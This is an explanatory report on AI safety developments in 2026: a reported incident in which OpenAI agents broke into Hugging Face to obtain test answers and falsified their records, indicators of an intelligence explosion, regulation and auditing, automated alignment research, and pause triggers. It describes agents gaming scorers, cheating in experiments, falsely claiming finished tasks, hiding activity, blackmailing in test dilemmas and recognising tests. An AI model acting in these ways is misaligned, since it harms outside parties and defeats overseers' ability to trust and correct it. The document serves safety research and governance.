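OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Booth reports that observers saw it as the first real case of AI doing what researchers had long feared. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" because, in her view, the models had a faulty reward and were doing a task that OpenAI had given them. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports the security expert Marcus Hutchins's view that OpenAI's announcement was primarily publicity and secondarily an admission.

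Khlaaf is right that the agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had told them to pursue. But that is not very reassuring, because the control problem is largely about AI systems that use unauthorised means to pursue goals people gave them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of misalignment.

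### What changed afterwards

People acted even without agreeing on what had happened. OpenAI locked away the model that was mainly responsible, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. It also paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" its most advanced models. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

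But OpenAI still decided for itself how long to pause, and in September it published the safety documentation for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders still depend on companies to tell them what happened. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, chose which days they would study and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

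The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every incident of this kind and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. This would help people learn from the dozens of smaller incidents that METR has documented at all the major companies.

The next warning may be harder to notice. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that she expected to find a few agents stealing answers but found organised teams. She thinks that within about six months, AI systems will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she is not sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late. She also feels that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months before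 to an AI takeover. This is only an impression, and the agents showed no ambition to take over anything. Her point about concealment is stronger, because the agents that faked their records could have used the same techniques on people.

Yudkowsky's argument is about events that happen by themselves, but people install fire alarms deliberately. One reader of his essay replied that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could agree in advance on a trigger, meaning an observation that sets off a response they have already chosen. The trigger would have to be based on something they can measure. People would still argue about whether it was set in the right place, but they could do so before the emergency.

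### Indicators of an explosion

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effect this is having. Evidence that an explosion is starting could come from the share of research that AI does, the efficiency of algorithms, the way companies spend their research budgets, and the speed of progress.

The share of research done by AI is the most direct sign of automation. A company could measure it by surveying its staff, tracking how researchers spend their time, or listing what AI systems may do without a person's approval. The share depends heavily on what counts as research, since AI can do far more of the coding than of the whole job. A high share also does not mean that progress has sped up, as Google DeepMind's experience suggests. The share is especially hard to interpret as it nears 100%. If the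 remaining human work is the bottleneck, a rise from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what matters in an explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, the yearly reduction is 84%. It would be about 98% if progress were twice as fast, and 99.999999% if it were ten times as fast. Huge accelerations look small as the percentage approaches 100, so it would be better to report the doubling time.

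Efficiency is also a poor measure of new abilities, because there is no earlier cost to compare them with. Where it can be measured, the improvement depends on the test. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, with part of the fall due to better hardware. Unless companies used the same tests every time, an acceleration would have to be very large to stand out from a range that wide.

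A company's research spending could show how much of its research is automated, because automation is hard to do without paying for it. As AI takes over the research, the company should spend more on computing power relative to salaries, and use more of its chips to run AI researchers instead of serving customers or training models. But computing power's share of spending can also rise without any automation. If it makes up two-thirds of a research budget, and the company doubles its spending on chips to train a bigger model while paying its staff the same, the share rises to four-fifths. The way the company uses its chips is more informative, but the company would have to classify what each chip is doing, and an experiment designed and run by AI could fit more than one category.

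An intelligence explosion would ultimately change the speed of AI progress, but that speed is also the slowest indicator. Evaluators can detect an acceleration only after several models have come out faster or better than the old trend implied. Tests also stop measuring improvement once models can answer their hardest questions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that one Anthropic model had reached the top of all the company's cybersecurity tests by early 2026. Estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up by October ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold. Even a clear acceleration could have an ordinary cause, such as more chips.

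The indicators are more convincing together than alone. If the total number of chips stayed the same while AI did more of the research, more chips ran AI researchers and efficiency doubled faster, there would be few explanations other than an intelligence explosion. But the indicators might not all change at once. A company could automate a great deal of its research while a bottleneck still held back efficiency gains, so an observer who waited for every indicator would lose time.

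None of this shows whether people are still in control. For that, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. One way to test a company's oversight is to tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see how often anyone catches it. Another is to check finished work for errors that reviewers missed. A company could also count the times AI systems tried to undermine its research, though it can only count the attempts it has noticed. For example, on July 18 OpenAI's count would have left out the attack on Hugging Face, which was already a week old.

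### Why tests of the models may mislead

Much of the evidence about whether AI systems are safe comes from giving them tasks and watching what they do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether the results mean much outside the specific test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. This is a serious limitation because an automated research company would consist of large groups of agents.

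Models can also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 correctly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good results hard to interpret.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases, the testers will see it misbehave about four times, a rate of 0.4%. The real rate in ordinary work could be 25 times higher.

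This uncertainty affects one of the year's most encouraging results. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. The new model may be much better behaved, but it also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion.

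Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were taking a test, and many of them kept going for days after they had the answer because of their ideas about how the scorer worked. So tests can make a model look worse as well as better. Developers need to know how it behaves in ordinary work, and they can learn this partly by monitoring that work.

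Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

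A safety argument based on limited ability is valid for now, but it would be among the first to fail in an intelligence explosion. Anthropic would then need evidence about its safeguards and its models' goals, and METR found that evidence weak. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These made its monitoring look worse, so someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

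### Who would see the indicators

Most of the indicators exist only inside companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the usual ways of spotting a dangerous product, such as customer complaints, tests by outside researchers and press coverage, depend on the product being released. If a company uses an AI system only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. Internal systems can also be more dangerous, because they often have fewer restrictions and more access to the company's code and computers. The attack on Hugging Face mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

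California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice on how companies can comply with its AI Act now cover at least some internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper compare the three.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to internal use? | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Same, for models with a link to New York | Probably, but nobody has tested this |
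| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | Same | High-level description of safety procedures; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| What counts as a change worth reporting? | Company sets the criteria | Same | Company judges whether its safety case still holds |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Duty applies throughout the model's life |

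The law is least certain in the EU. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably applies to a company that uses an AI system for its own work in the EU, because the act covers systems put into service for "own use". But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

All three sets of rules let companies decide when a system has changed enough to matter. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single adjustment was large enough to report. An intelligence explosion could happen this way, through thousands of small improvements with no launch date.

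The quarterly reports in California and New York are the most useful part of these laws for spotting an explosion, but they could easily come too late. In the example of an 18-month acceleration, people would have about 8 months left once the pace had doubled, and waiting for the next report could take up 3 of them. The report would also summarize risks without giving the underlying data or any of the indicators above. Neither state can independently check whether the summary is accurate.

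Employees may be a better source of warnings. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on what the company is doing about those concerns. The RAISE Act has no such provisions, but it makes large developers register with the state, so regulators at least know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a federal bill from 2025 had neither protections for whistleblowers nor a registration requirement. It would have let the government demand a company's code and models, but regulators would have had to know already which companies to investigate.

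### Required indicators and resident auditors

Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report a standard set of indicators to regulators and outside auditors. The reports would cover how companies divide their research budgets, how much of the research AI does, how fast efficiency is improving, which important decisions involve AI, and any incidents with internal systems. This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which require companies to report their conclusions about risk but not the figures behind them.

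Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report it in confidence, and that governments might receive only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets but could hide an explosion that started at one company while the others carried on as before. If five companies of equal size were progressing at the same pace and one tripled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 40%. Regulators would need each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

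Reports alone would not be enough, because a company can leave things out or fail to notice them. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. Two American regulators provide models for the second option. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can see monitoring data as it comes in. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest ones.

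A resident auditor at OpenAI might have heard in late May that agents were exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. A good one would have told the security staff who dealt with the crash in July, and could have asked for a pause in testing before the attack. Nobody can be sure of this, but the failure was largely that information didn't reach the right people, which auditors can fix.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Inspectors at a power plant know what temperature is dangerous, but AI auditors would have no agreed threshold for concern. They would also have far more material than they could read, so they would need AI tools, which might share the faults of the systems under inspection. Even if auditors found a problem, it might not be fixed in time. The Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that its supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed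 but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Auditors in AI companies would need to report to someone who could act within days.

These requirements would take companies time and money, and Chan, Winter and colleagues think the strongest of them should apply only to companies at the front of AI research or with AI above some level of ability. That is sensible for an intelligence explosion, because only a few companies have enough computing power to start one. But the list of covered companies would need frequent updates, since a company could start to meet the criteria between reviews.

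### The voluntary agreements of autumn 2026

For now, the United States has chosen a lighter approach. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points focus on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions.

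The agreement is "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court, but it now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the companies meet these deadlines, outsiders will be checking safety at all six within a few months of the agreement, far sooner than a new law could have required.

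How much the auditors see will depend on the agreement's details. NPR found that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess, may have conflicts of interest, and work without uniform rules. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason not to be too critical. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack but still needed OpenAI's permission to look. The agreement would be much more useful for spotting an intelligence explosion if the auditors could see internal models and research indicators, and could report their findings to the government without asking the company first.

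It is also unclear how independent the government's own experts would be. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests would detect anything important.

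In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be valuable, because a fault in one company's systems may well exist in another's. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It would not oblige Google, Meta or a Chinese company to tell the signatories if an intelligence explosion began there.

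## Which alignment research must come first, and which could be left to AI systems?

AI systems can already do alignment research on problems where a computer can score the result, so people could leave much of that work to them. Before handing over the rest, people need to know whether automated researchers are trustworthy and how to check work that no computer can score. Without this knowledge, even an early warning of an intelligence explosion would be of limited use, because nobody would know whether to rely on the safety research that AI systems produced during it.

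### The case for automating safety research

If AI makes capability research ten times faster, it might make alignment research ten times faster too. Researchers would then do as much alignment work per step in capability as they do today, but in a tenth of the time. If alignment research became only three times faster, they would do 30% as much work per step. Even today's amount of work per step may not be enough, because alignment is still unsolved.

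*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how a handover might work, drawing on proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Developers start with AI agents that can run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). People and agents then gather evidence on whether the next generation is scheming. If the evidence against scheming is strong enough, the new agents join the research and help assess the generation after them. People delegate more at each step, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant work.

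The plan is attractive because nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Each generation only has to deal with a slightly more capable one. But each step depends on the ones before it. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60%.

The plan will work only if the first automated researchers are trustworthy enough, people or trusted systems can check their work, and companies reserve enough computing power and time for it.

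### What automated researchers have done so far

The best evidence for the plan comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

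The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

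The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new subjects, and one worked for both mathematics and coding while the other worked only for mathematics. When they applied one of the best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied the idea badly and that it could still work at that scale.

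A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, dealt with problems closer to a company's everyday safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. For all ten problems, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

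Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is still good evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

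One of their experiments closely resembled the handover plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a capabilities index), and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same kind of audit that produced the final result.

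### Whether the first automated researchers would be trustworthy

The agents in the April experiment cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which bypassed the weak teacher that the experiment was about.

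In the August experiment, an AI monitor had to approve the code for each method first. Chen and colleagues later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In two-thirds of those, the agents were just re-running the same method, hoping for a lucky score, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues also say the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

AI systems cheat more often when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Some alignment problems may also be too hard for the agents working on them, and their most useful output would then be an honest report of failure.

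Better alignment training might make automated researchers more honest, if its effects carry over to situations the training did not include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about why to behave well, the rate fell to about 3%.

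Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice brought the rate down to about 1%. This worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, even though the conversations looked little like the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

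Training a model on near-copies of a test is inefficient and can also do harm. Kutasov and colleagues found that it raised the model's score on the test but not on separate audits, which makes a problem harder to detect without solving it. An automated researcher told only to raise an audit score could easily make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

Jack Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results above, where some training carried over and some did not. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their best methods work, and they don't claim that those methods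 would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Such training may be common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever they think their grader (the system that scores their work) will reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain style of programming while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse.

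The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows whose preferences the model follows. If a model uses the style 80% of the time when the grader supposedly likes it and 30% when the grader supposedly dislikes it, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that followed its users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. o3's gap tended to grow during training, while its preferences between users, developers and other authorities changed much less. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a different model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

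They found a similar pattern for honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty strongly affected whether a late version of o3 kept its promise, but made little difference for an early version.

The experiment shows how a model could do well on honesty tests merely by pleasing whoever marks them. It used unfinished versions of an older model, so it does not show that released models behave this way. An automated researcher that did behave this way would aim for results its reviewers approve of, which is harmless only if the reviewers can tell good work from bad.

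### Whether anyone could check the work

In a paper written at the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to AI systems could fail even if none of them is scheming. Some research tasks are "crisp", such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, and experts reliably agree on whether the result is right. Other tasks are "fuzzy", and people judge some of them badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a much more capable one.

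Alignment research has more of these tasks than capability research does. A developer who wants a more capable model can train one, measure its performance and try again. But nobody can safely test alignment by putting a possibly misaligned superintelligence in charge of something important to see whether it does harm. This seriously weakens the hope that AI will speed up both kinds of research equally.

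Mistakes by automated researchers could also be harder to spot than human ones. Training on people's approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents make some mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry.

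Even if every result is correct, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, then runs ten studies. A harmless system would pass all ten, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a schemer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so if the system passes all ten, the developer can put the chance that it is scheming at about 0.1%.

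Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every study. The chance that the system is scheming is then about 9%, and ten more studies based on that assumption would barely lower it. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents running on the same model also share training and blind spots.

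One possible remedy is to train agents on similar tasks that have known answers and rely on the skill carrying over. Another is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a question until a person has only one key point to decide. Bowkis and colleagues think neither is ready. Nobody can directly confirm that a skill has carried over to a task whose answers can't be checked, and existing debate methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

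Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that agents can work on weak-to-strong supervision because a computer can score it, and that a general solution would let developers automate research that no computer can score. But Wen and colleagues could score their own experiment only because they had the correct answers and hid them from the agents, so the experiment is weak evidence about problems for which nobody has the answers. So far they have found it much quicker to understand and verify the agents' ideas than it would have been to come up with them, though they expect some ideas to become hard to verify if agents are rewarded only for results.

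Looking inside models could provide a check that does not depend on how they behave in tests. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated from a preliminary audit of one language model that around 90% of the signals from its neurons have one main job. That would make models much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. *I Can See Everything*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls this a solid contribution but finds some of the excitement excessive. Researchers who know what single neurons do are still far from knowing what a whole system is trying to achieve.

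### Whether there would be enough computing power and time

Automated safety research is currently cheap. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 an hour on each agent, including the computing power for experiments. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each agent, not counting the chips it used for training, compared with $150 an hour for their human researchers.

The work is cheap partly because the experiments are short. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to run 150 trials. More chips would shorten this only if the trials didn't depend on each other's results. For this reason, Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability,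 where feedback is easier to get.

Companies probably would not reserve enough computing power or time for safety research on their own. Chips used for that research can't be used to improve a company's next model, which would be a real sacrifice in a close race. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They include Anthropic's massive use of computing power to speed up its own AI research, and the latest version of its safety policy, which dropped a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

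Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying its Mythos model. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which also shows that companies can make time when they want to. But two weeks is only long enough for four three-day trials in a row.

### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

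If people ended up with a superintelligence they could trust, they could leave many other problems to it. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies three kinds of problem that people cannot safely put off.

New weapons, an attempted coup, or a takeover by misaligned AI could come before aligned superintelligence does, so work on these problems can't wait for it.

Other problems may remain when AI systems can help with them, but the best opportunity to solve them will have passed. For instance, the first decisions about the rights of digital minds could set precedents that are hard to reverse, and slow institutions need to start work early. People also find it easier to agree on fair rules behind a "veil of ignorance", when they do not know who will benefit. Before an intelligence explosion, countries that each fear losing out might agree to share power afterwards. Once one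 of them was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to agree.

The remaining kind of problem affects how soon people get AI help, how good it is and who has access to it. A government whose rules make it difficult to use advanced AI might get good advice too late. If only one company or ruler had a superintelligent adviser, everyone else would have to work out how to get one without such help.

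Good advice would not remove the limits on human decision-making either. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

This analysis is persuasive, but the categories are broad. Nearly every law takes time to pass and sets some precedent, so people would still have to decide which problems are most urgent. Most scientific questions could wait, though waiting would harm people who are ill now. Aligning the first automated researchers clearly could not wait, because it is needed early and determines how good all the later help will be. Some of the work on aligning far more capable systems could wait, provided the first ones are reliable.

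### Hand over, slow down or look for a theory

Supporters of a gradual handover accept that they do not know how to align superintelligence, but they want to align the next system well enough for it to help with the one after. Wen and colleagues add that handing over each well-specified problem gives people more time for vaguer and riskier ideas that need human judgement. This is a good argument for automating work on well-specified problems immediately, but a much weaker one for letting agents judge whether their successors are safe.

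Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, wants people to solve more of the problem before superintelligence arrives, and to slow AI development now so that they have time. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and has since co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. He thinks the companies' plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. People can usually tell whether such models' work is good. Once models pass that level, they would increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

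Irving doubts that good behaviour will carry over by itself, partly because of his own experience. At DeepMind he worked on a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. People could see that failure and correct it, whereas a serious enough failure in a superintelligence might be irreversible.

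Irving's expectation of a sharp change at human level is a judgement about systems that nobody has tested. AI systems will probably surpass people at different times in different kinds of work, which could give researchers some early evidence. But his argument would still hold if the change were gradual, as long as people lost the ability to check the most important work before they found another way to check it.

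Christiano's backup plan at the Alignment Research Center relies on theory, according to Wiblin. Christiano thinks the current fixes are promising but partial, and that none can be relied on yet. He also thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. A backup that will probably fail does not make the main plan safe, but it is valuable because it may not fail for the same reasons.

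Theory may also be unusually easy to automate. Irving expects AI systems to suggest conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs, and thinks even a proof that an approach cannot work would be useful, because it would be a reason to abandon that approach. But a computer can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the assumptions hold for real models, and whether a mathematical definition of a concept such as honesty captures what people care about. These judgements are fuzzy, so people should work on the definitions early and could leave many of the proofs to AI.

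### Work that has to come first

On any of these views, people have work to finish before they let AI systems run alignment research:

- They need evidence that the first automated researchers are neither scheming nor merely pleasing their graders. That means auditing models during training, as Højmark and colleagues did, and keeping some tests out of training altogether.
- They need tests of research judgement with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects that the agents have not seen, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them.
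- They have to design the scores that automated researchers will try to raise, using several different tests for each problem, and store the final test data where the agents cannot reach it.
- They need a way to combine studies that share assumptions, and a standard, set in advance, for how strong the evidence must be before a new generation joins the research.
- They have to reserve computing power and time for safety research, through commitments that a company cannot drop when a competitor catches up.

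## How could AI development be slowed or stopped if control were in doubt?

A company that doubts its control over an AI system can stop working on it within hours, and OpenAI stopped part of its research this way in July 2026. Stopping every leading company is harder, because a company that stops alone falls behind the others. Stopping every country is harder still, and most of the laws and inspection equipment needed for that do not exist yet. People could prepare them now without deciding whether to use them.

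### How a trigger works

A trigger has four parts: a threshold, a way to measure whether an AI system has crossed it, a response agreed in advance, and someone responsible for carrying out that response. OpenAI had no such trigger for its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI now has a trigger with all four parts, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors track what its most capable models do in training and in tests that involve tools. The threshold is a likely breach of a critical security boundary. An alarm pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the rule is to pause the activity.

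The best feature of this rule is that a suspected breach is enough to trigger a pause. If staff had to confirm the breach first, suspicious activity could continue while they argued about it. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the model activity it covers. The rule also works only if the monitors detect the breach and OpenAI's own teams are willing to interrupt their colleagues.

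In August, OpenAI applied the same principle to a whole model. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in computer security if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Because OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This did not stop Astra, as OpenAI published the model's safety documentation the next month.

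### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The table shows the versions they published in 2025.

| Framework | Thresholds | Promise once a model crosses them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | **High:** as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | **High:** stronger security. **Critical:** halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
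| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | **Lower:** can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. **Higher:** dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly fitting two years' worth into one | **Lower:** stronger security and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable. **Higher:** stronger security still |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | **Acceleration:** AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. **Automation:** can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

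OpenAI and Anthropic have since made it easier to continue development. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if it could not meet the safety standard that a more capable model required, but the 2026 version dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant company adopted them.

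The companies are right that one company acting alone achieves less. But promises that depend on what competitors do are weakest in a close race, when they are most needed.

Thresholds based on the speed of progress are also hard to measure. Estimates of Anthropic's recent speedup vary so much that the company could honestly say it had or had not crossed a threshold of double speed.

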